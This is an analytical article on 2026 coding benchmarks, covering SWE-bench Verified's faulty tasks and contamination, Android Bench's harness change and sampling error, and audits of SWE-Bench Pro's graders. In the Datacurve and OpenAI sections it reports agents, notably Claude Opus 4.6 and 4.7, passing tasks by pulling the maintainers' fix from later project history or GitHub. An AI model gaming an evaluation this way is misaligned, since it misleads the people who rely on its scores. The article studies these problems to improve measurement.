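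The task's description contains only this report, but the maintainers' pull request also fixed two other issues. According to its release note, the function now also works with composite moduli, meaning non-prime numbers in place of the 17. The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often added the missing solution correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

A benchmark's owner could repair both tasks by adding the function name or the missing issues to the instructions, but the models would still have memorized the answers.

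### Passing a task that should be impossible

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require a new `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not ask for. While working on this task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had perhaps added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

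GPT-5.2 may have learned this from Django's release notes rather than from a copy of SWE-bench, and a programmer who had read the notes would know it too. But when someone fixes a bug in a live project, the release notes describing the fix don't exist yet, so this knowledge helps only with bugs that have already been fixed.

### Questioning models about the answers

OpenAI then tested whether other models had memorized tasks. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in Verified, and gave GPT-5 each task's ID, description, reference solution and tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. It could change its questions, the other model's general instructions and the opening words of that model's answer.

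After each turn, a judging model rated how much new information about the task the turn had revealed, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the earlier answers to plan its next attempt. For each case rated strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. OpenAI published one strong case for each model, and its staff reviewed those cases.

Gemini 3 Flash provided the clearest of the three examples. GPT-5's prompt contained only the ID of a Django task and a request for the full text and fix. Gemini's reply described how Django's username check allowed a line break at the end of a name. It also included the corrected pattern for both classes that needed it, with the right line numbers. Gemini could hardly have worked out these details from the ID alone.

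GPT-5.2-Chat was given a task ID and part of an issue saying that Django should not query its database when the username is missing. The model named the right file and method and wrote the two lines that the maintainers had added, including a check for a missing password that the excerpt did not mention. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference solution, but the model put the lines in the wrong place. The maintainers' check runs after Django has looked for the username under another field name, such as email. GPT-5.2-Chat's check runs before that, so it would reject a login that supplies only the other field. The model had apparently memorized the lines but not the whole patch.

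The Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence. The task was to stop the astronomy library Astropy from automatically converting one kind of data. Opus named the file and method, and quoted a comment and the four lines below it word for word. But the maintainers' fix deletes those lines, so Opus could have learned them from Astropy's earlier code without seeing the fix. An agent attempting the task can also read them in the codebase it receives.

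### How much memory adds to a score

OpenAI concluded that all three models had trained on at least some of the problems and solutions, but it did not publish how many tasks each model could recall. It also reported, without giving figures, that models were more likely to solve problems they had trained on.

Even a full count would not show how much memorization had inflated the scores. GPT-5 had each answer and used it to draw out what the other model had memorized, while an agent doing the task gets no such help. Memorization also raises a score only when a model passes a task it would otherwise have failed, and a model may have memorized a fix it could have written anyway. The Django username fix, for example, replaces one symbol in each of two patterns.

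The probe could also miss memorized details, because OpenAI chose models for it that do not reason at length before answering. GPT-5.2 recalled `edit_only` while reasoning about how to solve a task.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published that April, takes a more direct approach by removing the tasks that a model may have memorised and recalculating its score. Anthropic used a Claude model to compare every patch with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the model being tested had memorised it. The Claude model looked for signs such as identical comments and ignored similarities that any competent programmer's solution would have. If Anthropic's checks flagged any model's attempt at a task, it removed that task for all models.

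Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on the full benchmark and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%, a gap of 13.1 points. At Anthropic's main setting, which removed 8–15% of the tasks in each of three benchmarks, the gap shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic therefore concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement.

This is reasonable evidence that Mythos Preview was better at programming, but it doesn't establish how high either model would have scored without memory. The method can miss a model that remembers the idea of a fix but writes different code. It can also flag a model that solved the task itself. In one task, Mythos Preview developed and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the maintainers' patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. The later experiment with disguised code suggests a larger effect, but it isn't conclusive and it used other models.

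### How high a score is possible

If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score in February 2026 was 80.9%, about 13 tasks below that limit.

But GPT-5.2 had already passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Suppose a model passes 400 tasks (80%), including 31 of the 82 faulty ones. It has solved 369 of the other 418 tasks (88%) and could still learn to solve the remaining 49. Scores can therefore stall near 80% while models have room to improve on fair tasks.

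When Latent Space asked what the highest achievable score was, Watkins said it was hard to tell, and that models might already have reached it if contamination were excluded. SWE-bench's creators put it at 87–95%, according to Latent Space. Anthropic published the 93.9% six weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The table shows how many of the faulty tasks later models must have passed, even if they solved all 418 others. Opus 5's score is the September result from Vals AI, and the other scores are from R&D World (2026).

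| Model | Score on Verified | Faulty tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | about 52 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 57 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | about 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 67 |

So most of the 82 tasks were passable. Some agents may have memorized the maintainers' fix, or found it in the project's history or online. Agents could also pass without having seen the fix. An agent might guess a function name from the project's naming conventions, or notice that `nthroot_mod` has other limitations and fix those too. The audit covered tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, so o3 itself may have solved some of the 82 in a few of its runs. OpenAI's engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly.

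OpenAI did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation matters most. With a list of the 82 faulty tasks, anyone could score a model on them separately and read how it had passed them. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with such a record, including any requirements hidden in the tests and a second score on the cleaner tasks.

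### What OpenAI did not check

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had trouble with and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 tasks) were flawed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported that percentage as a share of the whole benchmark, but the 82 tasks are 16.4% of it. Faulty tests make a task harder to pass, so they should be much more common among the audited tasks than in the rest of the benchmark.

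The other 362 tasks probably have few tests that are too strict, because o3 solved them consistently. But they may well have tests that are too lenient, since those make a task easier to pass. OpenAI did not check for lenient tests, although the earlier audits had found wrong patches that passed. Overly strict tests lower a model's score and lenient ones raise it, so the audit alone can't show whether Verified made models look better or worse than they were.

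### The case for keeping Verified

Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, replied on Hacker News that Verified was saturated at 93.9%, but that any model below that score still had room to improve. The benchmark is therefore useful for developers of smaller or cheaper models. Other readers objected that saturation was only part of the problem, because OpenAI had also found unfair tests and memorised answers. One reader suggested trusting only large gaps between scores, which the earlier audits also support.

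In June, Press (2026) also rejected the argument that SWE-bench is invalid because it uses public source code. He argued that models scored about 0% at first, so they were not reciting answers. This is a fair point about the models of 2023, which had also trained on public code, but it is less convincing for later models, which can remember more and may have trained on many copies of the benchmark itself.

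Epoch AI still runs Verified but now labels it "Flawed". It previously estimated that 5–10% of the tasks had errors, well below the 16.4% that OpenAI's audit implies. Epoch AI also found that its own setup had been lowering scores. When it improved its harness and test environments and raised its limits on model output in February 2026, scores rose significantly on the same tasks.

### Who still reports it

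Anthropic held the top score on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI stopped reporting it, so OpenAI's rivals had reason to be suspicious. But Latent Space noted that OpenAI was not leading on SWE-Bench Pro either, where even Gemini 3 scored higher than OpenAI's models.

Other organisations moved away from Verified at different speeds. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, switched its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Anthropic continued to report Verified for several months, and Ganhotra notes that the company acknowledged signs of memorisation in a footnote to the Opus 4.7 release. Anthropic's comparison tables had no Verified score for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI no longer published one.

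In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still included Verified. The equivalent section of its 1 September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers only the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal versions of SWE-bench. By November, Cognition had announced a coding model without including Verified in its main comparison. The results table in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compares eight models on five other benchmarks.

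## Android Bench 1.0, March to August 2026

Google released Android Bench on 5 March 2026, ten days after OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It is built in nearly the same way as SWE-bench Verified, but for Android development. Most of its 100 tasks come from pull requests that public projects had already accepted. *Elevating AI-assisted Android development and improving LLMs with Android Bench* explains that Google hoped to show AI companies where their models were weak and to help app programmers choose a model. The best model solved 72% of the tasks in March, and by August four models had scores above 90%.

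### How Google chose the tasks

Google started with 38,989 pull requests. It kept those that fixed a reported issue, included tests, were at most three years old and came from a GitHub project with at least 500 stars. Reviewers then checked that the code compiled with and without the patch, and that the description gave enough context and covered every change in the pull request. They also estimated how long the work would take a programmer without AI. Finally, an Android specialist judged whether each task was complex enough and about Android.

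The check for unmentioned changes targets the fault OpenAI found in the SymPy task, whose tests covered two issues that the agent never saw. Google also repaired promising pull requests that SWE-bench's scripts would have discarded, by writing missing tests or issues and rewriting vague issues. These repairs should reduce false failures, though they probably make the instructions clearer than the average bug report.

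According to Harbor, 88 of the 100 tasks come from pull requests. Experts wrote the other 12 to cover areas that the pull requests missed. Twenty tasks include screenshots of the problem.

Google favoured tasks that use the tools it recommends to app programmers, such as Jetpack Compose for screens and Room for storing data. Other tasks involve build settings, cameras, foldable phones, or changes in a new Android version that break old code. Google also lists configuration changes such as rotation, which would cover the expense form.

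Most of the tasks are small. The median reference solution changes 32 lines and the largest changes 435, while the fixes in MobileDev-Bench change an average of 334.6. Google acknowledges that the tasks it selected tend to be simpler and more focused than the pull requests it started with. Libraries supply 58% of the tasks and apps 42%, although 63% of Android repositories on GitHub are apps. Google says libraries test whether a model can handle more restrictions and a more modular design. Library tasks are probably also easier to grade, because a unit test can call a library's functions directly. A high score is therefore mainly evidence that a model can make small repairs, often in code that has no screens.

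### From patch to score

The agent edits the codebase with shell commands and submits a patch, as in SWE-bench. The grader applies the patch and runs unit or instrumentation tests. Google runs each model on all 100 tasks five times and reports the average.

Google wanted the first release to measure models rather than agents or their use of tools, so it gave every model the same simple harness, an adapted version of mini-swe-agent. But a model needs some harness to work on a codebase, and the choice of harness affected the results.

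To limit contamination, Google put a canary string in every task file, but the original pull requests don't contain it, and the public dataset includes the reference solutions. Google staff also read transcripts of successful runs to look for cheating and for tests that were too lenient. Transcripts can show an agent downloading a fix, but they may not reveal that a model has memorized one. Google gives no figures for what its staff found, and its methodology does not mention removing later project history or blocking internet access.

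### The move to Harbor

At launch, scores ranged from 16.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 72.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026). GPT-5.5 raised the top score to 74.0% in May and still led in June. On 8 July, Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 84.5%.

Google changed the harness at the same time. It moved the benchmark to Harbor so that anyone could run the tasks with their own agent and share the results. It also replaced version 1 of mini-swe-agent with version 2. In version 1, a model wrote its commands as text inside a marked block, and the harness searched the text for them. In version 2, the model must send each command through its provider's tool-calling interface. Models given the old instructions kept writing commands as text, which the new harness did not run, so Google rewrote the instructions.

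Scores from the two harnesses are not comparable, so Google ran the older models again. In Google's *Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android*, it described the result as a minor shift in scoring. For some models the shift was large:

| Model | 9 June, old harness | 8 July, new harness | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 42.0% | 62.5% | +20.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 58.6% | 67.6% | +9.0 |
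| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4% | 67.0% | +8.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 80.2% | +6.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72.4% | 73.7% | +1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.7% | 68.7% | 0.0 |

Across the 16 models with new results, the average gain was 5.9 points, and no model's score fell. A seventeenth, Gemma 4 26B, has the same score, running time and cost in both months, so Google probably reused its old result. Some models may have lost many attempts under the old harness because they wrote commands in the wrong format. In SWE-Bench Mobile, one model's score had also varied sixfold between harnesses. But Google does not explain the individual score changes, and it changed several things at once.

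The order of the models changed much less than their scores. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, is 0.96 between the June and July results for these 16 models. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found almost the same correlation, 0.958, after a different kind of change. They repaired faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points. Even when the correlation is this high, one model's position can change a lot relative to another's. Gemini 3 Flash Preview went from 10.7 points behind DeepSeek V4 Flash in June to 7.8 points ahead of it in July.

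### What explains the rise

Every model on the July leaderboard except the apparent leftover used the new harness, so comparing their scores separates improvements in the models from improvements in the harness. With the new harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leader in March, scored 73.7% and Fable 5 scored 84.5%. The top score has risen 12.1 points since March, and 10.8 points of that rise remain when the harness is the same.

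The harness mattered more for GPT-5.5. Switching to the new harness raised its score by 6.2 points, more than the 4.3 points by which Fable 5 then beat it. The two comparisons differ because the new harness helped some models far more than others. Fable 5's lead over the March models might have been smaller with the old harness, but Google published no score for Fable 5 with that harness.

The last version 1.0 leaderboard in Google's *Android Bench* is dated 11 August and has a top score of 91.8%. Google had added eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5's July score of 84.5% was gone, and the entry at 90.9% is probably the same model with a new score, because a full run took 8.7 hours and cost $144, close to Fable 5's 8.0 hours and $133 in July. If so, Fable 5 gained 6.4 points in five weeks, and the new models raised the top score by only another 0.9 points.

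Chance would rarely move an average of five runs on the same tasks by more than about 4 points, so something must have changed, perhaps the setup, the tests or the model version available to Google. Google's list of updates for August does not mention a re-run.

These comparisons don't show how much exposure to public tasks contributed to the rise in scores. The March models had probably seen many of the pull requests too, so exposure can explain a rise only if newer models saw more of the solutions, remembered them better or looked them up more often. Any of these is possible. Google published the dataset in March, in time for some later models to train on it. In Cursor's tests, blocking access to public fixes lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score far more than the older Opus 4.6's.

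The 12 tasks that experts wrote could provide some evidence of whether models have memorized solutions, since no pull request contained the solutions to these tasks. If a model did much worse on them than on the other 88, memorization would be one explanation. But with only 12 tasks, each one changes the score by more than 8 points. The experts also wrote them to cover unusual areas, so they may be harder.

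### Sampling error with 100 tasks

Android Bench's 100 tasks stand in for a much larger number of similar tasks that Google could have chosen. Another 100 would have given a somewhat different score. If an agent attempts each of n tasks once and solves a share p of them, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance difference, is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{100}}=0.03$$

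for a score of 90%. That is 3 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice as large, so a score of 90% is compatible with anything from about 84% to 96%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, so it doesn't cover any bias from Google's preference for small changes and libraries.

Running each task several times helps only in part, because the error has two sources. An agent may be lucky or unlucky in a particular attempt, and the benchmark may happen to contain tasks that suit it. With r attempts at each task,

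$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(B+\frac{W}{r}\right)}.$$

B is the variance of the agent's chance of success across tasks. W is the variance of a single attempt at a task, averaged over tasks. That variance is zero for a task the agent always or never solves. B and W add up to p(1 − p). Increasing the number of attempts shrinks only the second term.

For example, suppose an agent always solves 80 of the tasks and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Its expected score is 90%, with B = 0.04 and W = 0.05. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

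| Attempts per task | From luck in the attempts | From the choice of tasks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 36 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Five attempts per task are clearly better than one, but going from five to 36 would cost seven times as much and barely make the score more precise. Improving precision much beyond that would require more tasks.

Google publishes a 95% interval for every score. The interval for the model at 90.9% runs from 86.2% to 95.4%, about 4.6 points either way. Random variation between attempts could account for at most 2.5 points after five runs, so the intervals evidently also include variation from the choice of tasks.

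### Why the leaders cannot be ranked

The three highest scores in August were 91.8%, 90.9% and 90.8%. Their intervals overlap almost completely, and the lowest interval, from 85.6% to 95.6%, contains all three scores.

Two models with overlapping intervals are not necessarily tied. All the models attempted the same tasks, so an easy selection would have raised all their scores, and part of the error cancels out when we compare them. Luck in the attempts does not cancel out, and for two agents like the one in the example, it alone gives a margin of about 2.8 points on the difference between their scores. That is three times the gap between first and second place. The gap between second and third is 0.1 points, less than one attempt out of the 500 behind each score.

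Larger gaps can be uncertain too. 9to5Google's *Google is changing how it judges AI models for Android coding* called Fable 5's July lead over GPT-5.5 "rather comfortable". The lead was 4.3 points, but the models' intervals overlapped, running from 79.9% to 88.8% for Fable 5 and from 73.5% to 86.6% for GPT-5.5. Comparing the two models task by task would better show whether Fable 5 was really ahead.

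In August, the leading models differed from their nearest rivals more in cost than in accuracy. A full run cost $175.40 with the model that scored 91.8% and $7.20 with one that scored 87.6%. Google warns that a model can have a low cost because it gives up early, so the cost figures are useful mainly for comparing models with similar scores, like these two.

The leading model still failed about eight tasks in an average run. Some of those tasks may be faulty, as many of the last unsolved tasks in SWE-bench Verified were. In September, Google introduced version 2.0, with tasks that take an engineer days, to test agents on larger and more ambiguous work (Google, *Android Bench 2.0*, 2026).

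### How much repeated runs differ

Bjarnason and colleagues estimated run-to-run variation from 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models in two harnesses. Even at a temperature of 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token, an agent's score had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs, so a single run is still unreliable.

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of 500 tasks, detecting a real improvement of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting 1 point takes about 36. With 100 tasks of the same kind, an evaluator would need five times as many runs, about 45 and 180, to get the same number of attempts. Google's five runs are far too few to detect such small differences. Even 180 runs would show only which model was better on those 100 tasks.

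Models also differ in how consistent they are. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents modify 32 web applications in response to a series of requests, repeated its full evaluation three times for several models. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, while those of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were only 0.001 apart in the main results, which is too small a gap to rank them. *EvoWeb* cautions that these figures do not include variation from the choice of applications.

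### How machine limits change scores

Running an agent on a different machine can also change its score. Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of problems with its computers. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

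For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six sets of limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

Raising the resource limits to three times the recommended amount cut machine failures from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score did not clearly change, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits reduced failures by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points because agents could now use approaches that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries, which uses up all the memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematics themselves and need much less. Strict limits therefore favour agents that use fewer resources, and the ranking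 of two models can depend on the machine.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving agents five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 tasks, each attempted ten times. Anthropic recommends treating leads of less than 3 points with suspicion unless the setups are known to match. It has also seen scores vary with the time of day, probably because model services slow down when they are busy, but it has not measured this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method to set its time, processor and memory limits, and it has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

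Android Bench may be more sensitive to machine limits than SWE-bench, since building an app and running an emulator both take a lot of memory. Harbor lists minimum machine specifications for Android Bench but no maximum. Outsiders have been able to share their own results since July, and a difference of a few points between their scores and Google's could come from using different machines.

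## SWE-Bench Pro and its audits, 2025 to July 2026

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended that other companies switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Over the next five months, an independent reviewer, the startup Datacurve and OpenAI each audited the benchmark. All three found that its tests often gave the wrong result, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July.

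### Larger tasks and private code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro* that in 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the fix changes only one or two lines. For the new benchmark they collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, mostly in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and left out changes of up to ten lines. The average reference solution changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. They took at most 100 tasks from any one project, so that none would dominate as Django did in the original SWE-bench.

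| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can see the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for checking later whether models have adapted to the public set |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 codebases bought from startups | Private, but Scale publishes the scores |

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release the source on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this legal risk to deter AI companies from training on the code, but it deters only companies that think the licence applies to training. The licences also don't stop an agent from looking up the fix during a run.

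SWE-bench required pull requests linked to issues. For SWE-Bench Pro, Deng and colleagues instead looked for pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of a project) in which the second solved a problem and changed the tests. Commit messages are often incomplete or missing, so people wrote the task descriptions from any discussion they could find. Engineers built the environments by hand, ran each reference solution several times to exclude flaky tests, and removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

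### What the requirement texts add

Each task has a problem statement written like an issue, followed by a list of requirements. If the tests call new functions, an interface section gives their names and inputs. This should prevent false failures like those in Verified's pylint task.

One task is to make Open Library, the Internet Archive's book catalogue, fetch missing book details from Google Books. The problem statement explains why this would help and what should work afterwards. The requirements name a function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, and the file it belongs in. They also specify that the program must log a warning and store nothing if Google returns more than one book.

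Removing the requirements and interface lowered GPT-5's score from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false failures, because agents without this guidance write more varied solutions than the tests accept. False failures probably explain much of the drop, but removing the guidance also makes the tasks harder, because agents must then work out which files and functions to change. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

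### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. The models did improve, but the two scores come from very different setups. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% at medium reasoning effort, limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. In Deng and colleagues' main results, which had no $2 limit, GPT-5 at high effort scored 41.8%, compared with 25.9% under the limit, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42.7%, compared with 17.6%. The best score in the main results was 43.6%, by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

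Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% in Anthropic's own harness, according to Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro*. Wombatech lists 59.1% as the best score in Scale's standard setup in June 2026, about 16 points above Sonnet 4.5's result, though Scale may not have tested the newest models by then. The best score on the private commercial set was 47.1%.

From the start, models scored lower on the commercial set than on the public set. Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on the commercial set and 22.7% on the public set with the $2 limit, while GPT-5 at high effort scored 15.7% and 25.9%. The models' familiarity with the public projects could explain the gap, but the startup code in the commercial set may also be harder to understand.

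### A check of 100 tasks

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, an independent reviewer posted an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks and urged readers not to adopt the benchmark. The reviewer used Claude to compare the instructions with the tests and found many tests that barely checked the requested feature. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply one. The reviewer also found requirement lists that covered far more than the tests check and revealed details of the reference solution.

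In another task, the tests require a wrong answer. Flipt, a program for switching features on and off, has an operator called `isnotoneof`, which should return true when a value is not in a list. In the project's first version, a bug made it do the opposite, and the tests treat the wrong results as correct. For example, they require "false" for the value 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4. The project later fixed the bug, but the task uses the old tests, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. The usual check that the reference solution passes can't reveal this fault, because the reference solution contains the same bug.

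One person's review with a language model is weak evidence of how common such faults are, but anyone can confirm the Flipt example by reading the test. Another reader audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

### Datacurve's audit

In May 2026, Datacurve compared SWE-Bench Pro's graders with those of its own new benchmark, DeepSWE. It drew 30 random tasks from each and had ten configurations of leading models attempt every task three times, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem, and Datacurve compared that judgement with the grader's result.

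VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the SWE-Bench Pro graders were wrong in about 32% of the attempts. In one task, the maintainers' fix reorganised a private helper function. An agent put the same logic where the program needed it, and failed because the test tried to import the helper.

VentureBeat also writes that the graders accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. These figures must be shares of all attempts, because they add up to 32.5%, in line with the reported total error rate. The wording suggests 8.5% of the wrong solutions and 24% of the correct ones, but then the overall error rate could not exceed 24%. Datacurve gives slightly different figures, 8% false positives and 25% false negatives, which also add up to about a third.

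### What grader errors do to a score

If both figures are shares of all attempts, correcting the average score is simple. We subtract the false passes and add the false failures:

$$\text{corrected average} = \text{reported average} - 8.5 + 24 = \text{reported average} + 15.5 \text{ points}.$$

Suppose the ten configurations had a reported average of 50%. Out of every 100 attempts, the result would be:

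| | Grader passes it | Grader fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is correct | 41.5 | 24 | 65.5 |
| The patch is wrong | 8.5 | 26 | 34.5 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The corrected average is 65.5%. In this example, 17% of the passes and 48% of the failures are wrong, so a failure is very weak evidence of whether the patch works. The mistaken reading of the two percentages would give a corrected average of 61.5%.

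Grader errors also make models look more alike. Let α be the share of wrong patches that the grader accepts and β the share of correct patches that it rejects. A model that really solves a share t of the tasks then gets a score of

$$s = (1-\beta)\,t + \alpha\,(1-t) = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,t.$$

In the example, α is 8.5/34.5, or about 25%, and β is 24/65.5, or about 37%. The factor in front of t is then 0.39, so a real difference of 10 points between two models appears as about 4 points. This assumes the grader's error rates are the same for every model, which is unlikely to be exactly true. For instance, a weak model's broken code may fail even lenient tests. Because the error rates probably differ between models, the 15.5-point correction applies to the average of the ten configurations, not to any one model.

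The percentages are uncertain. Datacurve's judge was a language model, which can also be wrong, so the percentages measure how often the judge disagreed with the graders rather than how often the graders were wrong. The 900 attempts also cover only 30 tasks, so if a faulty test tends to reject nearly every correct patch for its task, the margin of error on the 24% could be as large as 15 points either way.

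Datacurve also found agents copying answers. SWE-Bench Pro's containers included the later project history, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the maintainers' fix from it in more than 12% of the reviewed attempts. Gemini models did this in about 1% of attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did. VentureBeat reports that these copies made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. In the conference talk *DeepSWE*, Datacurve engineer Shi (2026) instead gave these percentages as how often the two Claude models tried to recover a fix. VentureBeat's version fits better with the 12% figure.

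### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI began with an automated filter that read each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways:

- **Agents and a researcher.** Agents based on OpenAI's Codex inspected the project, ran tests and studied failed attempts, to distinguish a real gap in the instructions from one that an engineer could fill by reading nearby code. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%).
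- **Software engineers.** Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They first formed their own opinion from the instructions, tests and reference solution, and could then consult the automated analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

OpenAI combined two reviews, one by engineers and one by agents, into an estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are faulty. The faults were overly strict tests, missing requirements, tests that check too little, and misleading instructions. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

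The engineers could see the automated analysis before choosing a final label, which may have made them more likely to find fault. But neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so the real number of broken tasks could be higher.

These errors matter to OpenAI because coding scores inform its decisions about releasing models, including those under its Preparedness Framework. If a benchmark rejects correct work, OpenAI might underestimate a model and release it with too few safeguards. It might also overestimate what agents can do alone if they pass by copying, and set the wrong research priorities as a result.

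### How models can pass broken tasks

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. That score corresponds to 587 tasks. By the agents' count, 531 tasks were not broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 that were. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 broken tasks.

Broken tasks that check too little are easy to pass, but there are too few of them to explain the score. The agents counted about 30 and the engineers 69. To reach that score, a model that passed them all would still have to pass at least 26 or 36 tasks with other faults, depending on the count.

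An agent can also pass a task with a missing requirement by making the same choice as the maintainers. Of 27 tasks whose instructions Dan and colleagues repaired, nine had already been passed by at least one configuration. But every configuration they tried failed a task from the security scanner Vuls until they added a missing detail to its instructions. In that task, the program must report the names of installed Mac apps. The original instructions said to use the name of the app's folder, `Sample.app`, if the program can't read the app's name, but the test expects `Sample`.

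Other passes came from copying. Of the 351 tasks that one model had solved with fixes from GitHub, 114 (15.6% of the benchmark) no longer passed once GitHub was blocked. Models may have memorised other fixes from training. Copying can therefore inflate an 80% score while strict tests lower it, and the two errors partly cancel out.

Scale AI's own staff, working with the company Reflection AI, later confirmed that the benchmark had serious problems. For the revised version, released in October 2026, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking flagged tasks. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. This total of 480 is much higher than OpenAI's because 247 of the tasks had faults in the grading setup or environment. Some scripts, for example, ran a project's entire test suite and could run out of memory or time.

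Engineers added missing requirements to a flagged task's instructions but did not change tests to match the instructions. If the tests were at fault, they usually removed the task. Once they had revised the instructions, another engineer who had never seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new instructions alone.

Each of the 642 remaining tasks was solved by at least one leading model, and Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them. The repairs made the benchmark fairer but also showed that it was nearly saturated. Dan and colleagues also selected a harder set of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on this set are lower, ranging from 52.9% to 98.0%, partly because the tasks were chosen for those failures.

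### DeepSWE: newly written tasks

OpenAI ended its audit by calling for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. DeepSWE had already taken this approach, with 113 tasks across 91 open-source projects in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. Engineers wrote the tasks from scratch, and Epoch AI notes that the solutions never became part of the projects, so models had no public fix to remember or look up when the benchmark came out. That protection weakens with time because Datacurve has published the tasks with their reference solutions.

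Shi says many of the task writers maintain the projects their tasks are based on. Their instructions average 2,158 characters, less than half the length of SWE-Bench Pro's, but their reference solutions add an average of 668 lines, compared with about 120 for SWE-Bench Pro.

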